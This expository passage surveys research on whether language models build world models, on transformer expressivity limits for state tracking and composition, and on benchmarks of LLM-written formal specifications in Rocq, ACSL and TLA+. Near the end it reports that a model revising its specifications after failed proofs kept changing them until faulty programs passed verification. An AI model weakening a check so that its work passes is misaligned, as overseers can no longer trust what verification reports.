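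They also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These scores are out of date, but the test is directly useful for specifications, because two wordings of the same requirement should permit the same behavior.

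### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by the force of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

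Instead of probing the network, they studied how it generalized from a small amount of new data. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at only 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its other predictions were poor. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that fit the network's answers. Newton's law is

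F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one sample of systems, the search found that F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

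They found a likely reason when they took networks that already played Othello and trained them to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the right board. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict a move, and its original training did little to make it distinguish boards that allowed the same next moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's failure to learn the law of gravity to its design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute the force. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers for the positions and added a little noise in training to make the predictions more stable.

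The result then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With the last 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law because they give the planet's position and velocity.

So the same type of network can learn either Kepler's description or something close to Newton's. The evidence for the Newtonian description comes only from probes, and the task was easier than in the original study because the sun's pull was the same in every system. The bigger worry for specification is that the network with the longer history made better predictions. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked that network, which had learned ellipses, and ellipses fail when, for example, Jupiter deflects a comet.

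### What researchers find in large models

Researchers look for single concepts and facts because nobody can list every state that a conversation with a commercial chatbot might describe. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) organizes the findings into three kinds of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. *Principled* understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

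Their main example of the first kind is from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic, its developer, trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few items from a very long list. One item became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. When the researchers fixed this item at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

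This provides some of what Titus asked for, since changing the internal state changed the output as the state's supposed meaning predicts. But it shows only that the item influences what the model writes about. For a specification, it would matter more whether the model could keep track of which bridge was closed after several changes. Researchers still dispute how faithfully sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a network uses.

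Experiments that interfere with parts of a network suggest that certain layers add facts the model has learned about a subject, such as a bridge's location, to the activations for the subject's name. The evidence that networks also learn rules includes grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts getting new examples right, usually while becoming simpler internally.

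A model that has learned a rule may still use shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models use many mechanisms in parallel, including memorized passages, common word sequences, rough rules of thumb and more general principles. They therefore prefer to ask which mechanism handles a particular task. An engineer usually can't tell, because a model might apply a rule to one requirement and complete the next from a familiar example, and both answers could look equally good.

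More recent papers disagree about how much models use the representations that probes find. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2's activations encode places and dates, and that a model's activations at the end of a prompt encode general properties of the answer it is about to write. The paper concludes that language models develop world models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) mentions an argument that such representations may not be available for later predictions. Its title suggests that putting a few worked examples in the prompt partly remedies this.

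### A model that nobody stored

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz knows about the Othello experiment and the places in Llama-2, but he rejects the usual conclusion from such evidence. The introduction to Barenholtz in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* describes a language model as storing "no facts, no model of the world" and producing each word from the words before it. He objects that a brain exists to produce useful behavior. He asks why a brain would build a stand-in for the world if its input already contains enough information to reconstruct the world and it could use that input directly. He compares language models with brains in this respect.

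This explains how a system could manage without a model, and the Othello network's shortcuts late in the game fit his account. But a model can also save work. The same board determines which empty squares are legal moves, so it is efficient to compute the board once and use it for every square. It is also difficult for him to explain why the network's predictions followed the altered boards when the list of moves still described the original ones.

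Barenholtz has a better point about the word "stores". The Othello network's weights contain a procedure for working out the current board from the moves, not the board itself, and the result exists only while the network is processing that game. The same is true of any situation a language model reads about in a prompt. This makes Worden's proposal to keep agreed facts in a separate record more attractive, because a model that has to work out the situation again for every reply can get it wrong each time.

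### Likely inputs and permitted inputs

Training mainly improves a network's predictions about common situations. Suppose that in a rare situation a network gives the correct next word a probability of 1%, when a better network would give it 50%. Its loss on that word is about 3.9 higher. If the situation comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss rises by only about 0.000004, so training hardly corrects the error.

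A specification has to hold for every permitted input, however rare, just as a single counterexample refutes an entailment. In the textbook aircraft example, "the wheels are turning" and "the plane is moving on the runway" are true together on almost every landing. A network that treated them as one state would predict most landing reports very well, but it would also accept the rule that left the plane without reverse thrust on a wet runway. The Othello networks similarly merged different boards when the difference didn't affect the next move.

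A model of a situation can also contain errors even when each part is very likely to be correct. The linear probe that classified 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Those errors may come from the probe rather than the network, but a specification with 64 conditions, each correct 99.6% of the time, would have the same problem.

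Engineers can apply the same-state test without looking inside a model. They can give it two login histories that end with the same failure count and ask what should happen after another failure, or give it two equivalent wordings of a rule and compare its answers on the same cases. Different answers reveal a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer, but matching answers are weaker evidence because the model can make the same mistake both times.

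The networks trained on random games and random routes handled unusual situations far better than those trained only on expert games and shortest routes, which suggests that training for specifications should also include unusual cases. Developers could have programs generate these cases and compute the correct result for each. This would help most where a program can determine the result, as it can for logins but not for the plane on the runway. It would still not guarantee a coherent model, since the network trained on 91 million random routes scored only half the maximum on the same-state test.

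## Whether the transformer architecture can compute compositional meaning

More varied training can't help a network whose design rules out the required computation. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute when it answers immediately. The claim that a model "can't do composition" may mean that no transformer could do it, that training hasn't produced one that does, or that a complete system still fails after writing out its reasoning and running programs. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

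### How a transformer processes a sentence

As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer first turns each token into a vector that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer, every position takes in information from other positions, a step called attention, and then a small network processes each position separately.

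Attention works by matching. Each position's vector yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another position's key gives a score, which is high when the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. In "the valve on the tank is shut", the position for "shut" might give most of its weight to "valve", so the next layer starts from a vector that combines the two. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries and keys. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

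A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, which makes training fast. But it uses the same number of layers for a five-word sentence and a fifty-page document. If each step in understanding a text needs the result of the previous one, a long enough text requires more steps than the network has layers.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them.

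| Move | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap places 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Swap places 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Following a thousand moves one at a time takes a thousand steps, but combining them in pairs is faster. The first two moves amount to one rule, which sends the first cup to third place and shifts the next two one place left. The last two amount to another, which swaps the cups in places 1 and 5 and those in places 3 and 4. Two people could work out these rules at the same time, and a third could then combine them. Each round of combining halves the number of rules, so a thousand moves take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

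The number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, though with three cups it doesn't have to. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), two running counts are then enough, and one of them only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even. These counts take a fixed number of rounds however long the text is. Five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows such a shortcut.

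The example matters because David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking any system with finitely many states can be converted into a problem about five cups. The states might be the counts in a login system, or the roles of servers that trade places when one fails. Working out whether a nested condition is true, such as "A, and not (B or (C and not D))", also converts into a cup problem.

### What one pass cannot compute

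Theorists state the limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs "true" when at least a set number of its inputs are true. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth, the longest chain of gates, stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In the larger class NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, like the number of rounds for the cups.

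In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that every transformer that answers in one pass can compute only functions in TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the network have at most about log n bits for a text of n tokens. A few levels of gates can reproduce each operation in a layer, and threshold gates are needed mainly for the averages in attention. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed.

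Barrington's result shows that tracking the five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If a one-pass transformer could solve it for any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still treats this as an assumption. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that a transformer would remain in TC⁰ even if it used far more precise numbers than any real one does.

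The theorem can't explain why a model misreads a one-page requirement. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, it concerns exact answers to sufficiently long inputs. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Even a million swaps would take only twenty rounds, and a network with a few dozen layers has enough layers for that.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit for inputs of definite size. Their problem is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. A prompt might list the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n mothers, then ask for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer can't always answer correctly if

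H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of the vector each head produces, and p is the number of bits in each number.

The proof imagines three people. Xavier has the question, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Faye knows the mothers' professions. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can name John's mother, but Faye doesn't know which mother the question is about, so she must send every mother's profession. That takes n log₂ n bits if each of n mothers can have any of n professions. An attention layer has the same problem, because it computes the query for "John" before it has found his mother. The position for "John" receives only a weighted sum of the information about professions, which can hold H(d + 1)p bits.

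A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can hold 198,144 bits, which is too few once there are about 14,400 mothers. With 20,000 mothers, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 10% of random questions wrong.

A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can find the mother and the second her profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to deeper networks by using longer chains of functions for networks with more layers. Ordinary text usually needs only short chains. In "If a login fails, the server records this event and forwards it", a reader needs only two steps to connect "it" to "this event" and "this event" to the failed login.

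### Writing the steps down

Most current models write intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain of thought, and each pass can use everything written so far. In the cups example, a model can write the new order after every swap, so each pass needs only the latest order and the next swap.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can solve for an input of length n:

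| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every finite-state problem, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealized transformer, in which attention averages equally over the best matches and the layers rescale their inputs in a nonstandard way. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. It adds up the machine's past moves to get its current position on the tape,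 then finds the symbol there by looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was at that position.

This matters for *entailment*. Many specifications consist of rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and one conclusion often triggers the next rule. A transformer that answers in one pass can't always work out what follows from such rules, unless TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. It can if it writes out enough intermediate steps. Rules that also contain "or" are harder. Checking entailment then means ruling out every case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that in general, with a language model or any other computer.

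Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a very long series of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation.

### What training finds

To see what transformers learn, Li and colleagues trained small ones on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The networks had to give the objects' order after every rearrangement without writing any steps. The researchers used probes to see which layers contained the final order. They also changed the first rearrangement, restored the original activations at some positions, and checked whether the original answer came back.

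They found no sign that the networks followed the moves one at a time. Some networks combined neighboring rearrangements in rounds, like the people with the cups, so each layer covered stretches about twice as long as the last. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then found the exact order in similar rounds. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a network learned. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. The odd-or-even networks usually failed sooner.

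So transformers can represent a good method for sequences of this length and can learn it in training, but the learned method doesn't work reliably on longer sequences. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a test with four kinds of change to a variable. The researchers trained transformers with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on up to 64,000.

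| Change | Example | Transformers trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x is 4 | Learned it, but failed on much longer sequences |
| Overwrite | x was 4 and is now 2 | Learned it, but failed on much longer sequences |
| Change by an amount | x goes up by 5 | Failed on much longer sequences |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | Didn't fully learn it even at the training lengths |

The contrast with the networks that Li and colleagues trained on five objects probably has to do with feedback. Those networks had to give the right order after every move, while the StateBench networks learned from the sequence and its final result. Networks with a different design, which carry a state forward from token to token, handled the first three kinds of change at every length tested.

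Two theoretical papers examine when training leads transformers to write useful reasoning steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce step-by-step reasoning that still works on longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer can lead to reasoning, but only with the right data.

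Before tracking any changes, a model must connect each property to the right thing. "The inlet valve is open and the outlet valve is shut" uses the same words as "The inlet valve is shut and the outlet valve is open." *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model gives each thing and its property a shared internal tag, called a binding ID, and answers a question about the inlet valve by retrieving the property with the matching tag. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which things and properties appear, and found that changing it affects which property the model assigns to which thing. This is direct evidence of a mechanism for composition. It also suggests testing models on requirements that list valves in one order and their states in another,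 since a mechanism based on order might assign the wrong states.

### "Not", "every" and "unless"

Specifications depend heavily on small words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, like the one in "impossible", or as the word "not". Among the earlier work it reviews, a 2023 study found that GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and that larger models could be worse until developers trained them to follow instructions. Elkins and Chun's 2026 audit of ethical decisions found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one.

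The theorems about depth don't explain these errors, since a single "not" needs no long chain of steps. Even with many negations, a reader only has to know whether their number is odd or even, because pairs cancel. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't determine this for inputs of every length, but Peng and colleagues note that the limit applies only at unrealistic lengths and that others have built transformers that count reliably in practice. The more likely cause is training, which leaves models sensitive to wording that makes no logical difference.

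StateBench similarly found that small models were nearly perfect on the easiest tasks in one format but close to guessing when the same changes appeared as edits to a spreadsheet. This kind of failure is more worrying for specification writers than a limit at a million tokens, because it can affect a single sentence.

Negation can also have more than one legitimate meaning. Suppose a rule lets users log in if they are not suspended, and the records don't mention Ben. Many rule-based systems would let him in because they treat a user as "not suspended" when nothing shows that he is. In ordinary logic, the missing record leaves the question open. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models apply the reading they are told to use, with a logic program to certify the right answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) builds negated versions of questions from existing benchmarks.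 An engineer could do the same with a requirement by asking a model whether Ben may log in and whether the rule bars him. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

"Every" raises the problem of scope, which is how much of a sentence a word governs. "Every alarm notifies an operator" can mean that each alarm notifies some operator, or that all alarms notify the same operator. The second reading entails the first, but if three alarms notify three different operators, only the first is true. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) studies how people and models interpret such sentences.

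"Unless" often combines negation and scope. In "The valve must stay shut unless the pump is off or the override is not active", the pump and override have four possible combinations, and the valve must stay shut only when the pump is on and the override is active. A model can list all four in a few written steps before it answers. Ten independent conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, and a program would check them better.

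### Long problems and outside tools

The best-known evidence that transformers fail at composition is "Faith and Fate", a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues. It tested models on tasks such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles, and GPT-4's performance fell as the number of required steps grew. The result no longer shows the limits of what models can do, since models that write out their reasoning now prove new mathematical theorems, but performance still declines on longer problems.

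StateBench also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They did well when values were set once or overwritten. When values were changed by an amount or swapped between variables, the models' accuracy fell to chance on inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. By the paper's measure, part of a standard collection of short Python programs resembles these harder tasks, because a change at almost any step could alter the result.

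A model can in principle solve such problems by writing out the steps, but it has to get every step right. If it copies and updates the order correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 swaps without an error. At 99.99%, the chance is about 61%.

A language model can write a program of a few lines that tracks a million swaps without error. A system that runs such a program doesn't need its network to track the state, so neither the theorems nor the StateBench scores show that the whole system must fail. The network must still interpret the requirement correctly. If it turns "every alarm notifies an operator" into code that sends all alarms to one person, the program will do exactly that, even when that person is unavailable.

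## How well language models write software specifications

When a generated specification fails a test, the language model may have misunderstood what the program should do. It may also have understood the task but broken a rule of the formal language, or written a correct specification that the proving software couldn't handle. Only a misunderstanding suggests that the language model lacks a semantic model of the task. Most published scores don't separate these causes, so a low score alone isn't evidence of misunderstanding.

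### Sorting every third number

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and leading models have long been able to write programs for nearly all of them. One problem, sort_third, asks for a function that sorts only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list. Given [5, 8, 7, 2, 4], it should return [2, 8, 7, 5, 4], because the 5 and the 2 trade places.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, specify this problem in Rocq, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Their specification has three conditions:

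- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.
- At every position not divisible by three, the output has the same number as the input.
- The numbers at positions divisible by three never decrease from left to right.

The conditions don't describe a sorting method, but together they allow only one output for each list. Without the condition requiring the same numbers in the output, the output 0, 8, 7, 0, 4 would pass, because the 8, 7 and 4 are where they should be and the two zeros are in order. A function that overwrote every third number with zero would satisfy the remaining conditions on every list.

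The remaining conditions form a weak specification, one that accepts incorrect behavior as well as correct behavior. Checking it against a correct program doesn't reveal this weakness, because the correct program passes.

### What the COINS score measures

Yang and colleagues therefore built a test, COINS, that checks each specification against both right and wrong outputs. They gave six models the description of each HumanEval problem and a correct program, and asked for a specification in Rocq. One of the six, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also had to prove that each model's specifications accept the right output, for an average of 756 inputs per problem. The researchers then put small errors into the correct programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and collected ten wrong outputs per problem. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of these.

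The best of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of the 164 problems (28.05%). GPT-5 passed on 25, Claude 4.5 Opus on 24 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on two. These scores look poor, given that the same models can easily write the programs themselves. For comparison, the researchers wrote their own specifications for every problem, had experts review them, and gave them to the same prover.

| Result with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as prover | Gemini's specifications | Human specifications |
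|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first right output | 100 | 124 |
| Accepts every right output | 46 | 50 |
| Also accepts no wrong output, as far as the prover could show | 46 | 50 |

The human-written specifications scored only 30.49%, so the score largely measures how well the prover finds proofs. Each problem requires hundreds of separate proofs. If each proof succeeded 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all 756 would succeed only 47% of the time. Rocq never accepts a proof of a false statement, so a success is reliable, but a prover can easily fail to prove a true statement.

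For every model, each specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise, but the sort_third problem shows how an incomplete specification could also pass the test. One of its three conditions requires the output to contain the original numbers. Any wrong output that meets this condition must violate one of the other two. If all ten faulty outputs merely had the numbers in the wrong order, a specification without the condition about the same numbers would still reject them all.

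The researchers also conclude that the models failed mainly by writing invalid Rocq and less often by misreading intent. This fits the weaker models, since only 13 of DeepSeek's 164 specifications were valid. It is less certain for Gemini, which wrote 36 invalid specifications but had another 82 fail during proving, where either the specification or the prover could have been the cause. The prover is the more likely cause in most of those cases, because 114 of the human specifications also failed at that stage.

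### Specifying a program that may be wrong

COINS gave the models a correct program to work from, but in practice, people verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. Three models received the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for C programs. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

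A faithful specification should make this proof fail when the program is faulty. Suppose the requirement is to lock an account after three failed logins, but the program waits for four. The study's four categories would then look like this:

| What the specification requires | Verification of the faulty program | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Locked if and only if there are at least 3 failures | fails | correct |
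| Locked if and only if there are at least 5 failures | fails | wrong |
| Locked only if there are at least 3 failures | passes | weak |
| Locked if and only if there are at least 4 failures | passes | misled |

A failed proof is therefore not enough to show that a specification is faithful. The rule with five failures also makes the proof fail, but it would reject a correct program too. To separate the categories automatically, the researchers ran each faulty program on up to 40 test cases, checking the specification at runtime, and counted how often the specification rejected right and wrong results.

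| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Not classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. Faulty code misled GPT-5.5 in 27 cases, while its specification was too weak in only six. The specifications in the 27 cases can still accurately describe what the program does, so they don't show that the model failed to understand the code. GPT-5.5 also had the requirement in those cases but treated the program's behavior as what the customer wanted, which is a failure of *intent*.

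In each of these 33 cases, the verifier would have approved a faulty program. GPT-5.5's specifications led to successful proofs for only 126 of the 500 correct programs, so about one in five of the programs that passed was faulty. That share would have been about one in eight if the collection had contained equal numbers of correct and faulty programs.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode to get concise answers, so the results don't show how well the models do when they reason first. The figure of a quarter is also probably too low for GPT-5.5, which tended to write complicated specifications that the automatic check couldn't handle. Its true rate could be between 26% and 60%, depending on how many of its 303 unclassified specifications were faithful. When people examined 50 of its specifications, they judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic check had found only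 seven. Those 50 included far more misled cases than the full set, so this doesn't mean the overall rate is double. But GPT-5.5 may have appeared to tie with the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini because the check couldn't classify so many of GPT-5.5's specifications.

### Why copying the program scores well

With correct programs, giving the models the requirement made the proofs less likely to succeed. GPT-5.5 had 183 successes out of 500 when it saw only the code and 126 when it saw both. In one problem, a diamond-shaped pattern starts as a single cell and gains a ring of cells at each step, and the program computes the number of cells at step n as

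2n(n − 1) + 1

GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification when given only the code, and Frama-C immediately proved that the program computes it. When also given the requirement, GPT-5.5 defined the number step by step, starting with 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells at each later step n. Both definitions give 1, 5, 13 and so on, but Frama-C couldn't prove that they always agree.

The step-by-step specification is more useful because it would not have matched the program if the programmer had got the formula wrong, whereas a copy of the formula would have contained the same mistake. Counting successful proofs therefore gives a higher score to the less useful specification.

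Feedback from the verifier has a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason about the requirement first and then revise its specifications after failed proofs, its successes on correct programs rose from 126 to 166. On faulty programs, its share of faithful specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell. The proof should fail when the program is faulty, but the model sometimes kept changing the specification anyway.

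The same study has good evidence that GPT-5.5 understood more than its ACSL suggests. On 557 of the programs, the researchers also used HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point of the program, then judges whether the program meets its requirement. GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the faulty ones. When it wrote formal specifications, only about a quarter of the correct programs passed verification.

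The model could usually tell whether a program met its requirement, which it could hardly have done without interpreting both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because HoarePrompt also made the model write out intermediate steps. HoarePrompt's verdict is still only the model's judgment, whereas a successful proof against a faithful specification would show that the program meets the requirement.

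### Models of whole systems

Contest problems require a function that takes an input and returns an answer. Engineers usually use TLA+ for systems in which many things happen at once, such as servers that exchange messages. A TLA+ specification lists the system's variables, the actions that can change them, and properties that should hold throughout. A program called a model checker then explores the states that the actions can produce and looks for one that violates a property.

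*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on descriptions in ordinary language and reported that 8.6% of their specifications were semantically correct. That figure covers 25 open-weight models, some with only one or two billion parameters, and the most successful of four kinds of prompt. None of the specifications from the other three kinds passed the model checker, but according to the study's own breakdown, at least 97% of those failures came from the test setup, such as a file the checker couldn't find. The other five models were commercial ones from 2024 and 2025, tested with a single kind of prompt. One of them, GPT-5, wrote valid TLA+ for all 26 test descriptions, and seven of its specifications passed the model checker.

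Passing is also weaker evidence than the term "semantically correct" suggests. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a specification can run in the model checker without describing the intended system. We can therefore learn little from the 8.6% figure about how well current models understand such systems.

SysMoBench is more informative because it compares each specification with recorded behavior of the real software. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for a spinlock, a simple lock that waiting parts of a program keep trying to take. For Etcd's version of the Raft protocol, which has ten times as much code, Claude's specification matched only 7.7% of the recorded kinds of action. When the team repeated the tests with 2026 models, according to SIGOPS, nearly all the specifications were valid TLA+, but on average they scored only about 46% for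 agreement with the software and 41% for the required properties. The Etcd specification that Claude recalled from the Raft paper was an extreme example of valid TLA+ that describes the software inaccurately.

A second mistake in Claude's ZooKeeper specification is an example of such an error. The servers number their election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves its counter to 2 and then processes the message. Claude's specification let a server process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own. The server in round 1 could therefore never process the message, although real servers routinely process such messages during elections. Claude had described a plausible protocol that differed from ZooKeeper's. The notation was correct, and no proof was involved.

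The original study also found that models broke 8.3% of safety properties but 41.9% of liveness properties. A safety property rules something out, such as two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) holding the same lock at once. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as every thread releasing the lock it took. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have limited ability to reason about time.

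Part of the explanation may simply be that models leave out fairness assumptions. A liveness property usually depends on one, for example that a thread which can act will eventually do so. Without it, the specification allows a thread to take the lock and then do nothing forever. Programmers rarely write this assumption down because the operating system normally ensures it. Omitting it is a gap in the domain knowledge D, like forgetting the stopping distance of Jackson's lift. The researchers found many missing or incorrect fairness assumptions, though logical and structural errors often made a specification fail before these mattered.

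The low rate of safety violations may also overstate how well the models write specifications. A specification in which no thread ever gets the lock satisfies the safety property, just as a plane with permanently locked thrust reversers satisfies the requirement that they deploy "only when the aircraft is moving on the runway".

### Which errors concern meaning

Many errors clearly concern notation. Bisharat and colleagues found models that wrote the mathematical symbol ∧ for "and" where the TLA+ checker requires /\, or added semicolons as in C or Java. We can't tell from these mistakes whether the model understood the system. Only a few hundred TLA+ specifications are public, compared with millions of programs in languages such as Python, so it isn't surprising that models mixed up the rules. The near-perfect syntax scores of the 2026 models suggest that this problem is going away.

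Yang and colleagues examined the 156 invalid Rocq specifications from their three best models. In 17% of them, the model had written a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, in a form Rocq doesn't allow. One example defined a sequence in which each number after the first four is the sum of the four before it. It was mathematically sound, but Rocq couldn't verify from its form that the calculation would always end. In another 22%, the model hadn't loaded a library it needed.

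The largest group, 45%, confused types, such as natural numbers with integers. These errors are harder to interpret. In Rocq, 2 − 3 is −1 for integers but 0 for natural numbers, so the choice of type can change what a formula means, as it did in the false statement about 3ˣ = 5. Rocq detected the mismatches in these specifications, but it can't detect a wrong type that a model uses consistently.

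A proof can also fail when the specification is correct. In one COINS case, the prover wrote a proof for three separate parts of a statement, but Rocq had already dealt with the two easy ones, so the method meant for the first part was applied to the third and failed. COINS allowed only three attempts per proof and used models from 2025 or earlier. In *VeruSAGE*, a study of proofs about systems written in the programming language Rust, the best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of 849 proof tasks. Since then, Claude has proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries, so weak proving is becoming a less convincing explanation for failures.

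Researchers can also design a test to reduce the effect of unfamiliar notation. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has agents specify contest problems in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and gives them its documentation, its source code and a worked example. An agent can check its specification on sample cases at any time and read the error messages. If it still writes a specification that accepts a wrong answer, unfamiliar syntax is probably not the cause.

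The errors most likely to be failures of understanding are the ACSL specifications that followed faulty code and the TLA+ specifications that described a textbook protocol. In both cases, the language model used valid notation and described something coherent, but the description didn't match the requirement or the real system. The model more likely applied a semantic model to the wrong thing than lacked one entirely. It may have done so because the code was faulty or because a similar system was more familiar.

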